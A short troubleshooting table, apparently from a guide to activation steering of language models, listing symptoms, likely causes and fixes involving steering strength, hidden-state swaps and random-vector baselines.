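| Fluent text without the behaviour | The strength is too low, the model doesn't use the information at that token, or the direction only correlates with the property | Raise the strength until the text suffers, then swap whole hidden states at that token. If the swap works, look for a better direction. If it doesn't, try another position. |
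| More of the behaviour, but broken text | The strength is too high for the number of steered tokens | Read a sample of replies and count only coherent ones. |
| Random vectors work almost as well | The behaviour changes under any disturbance | Subtract the random vectors' effect, and check whether reversing the vector reverses the result. |
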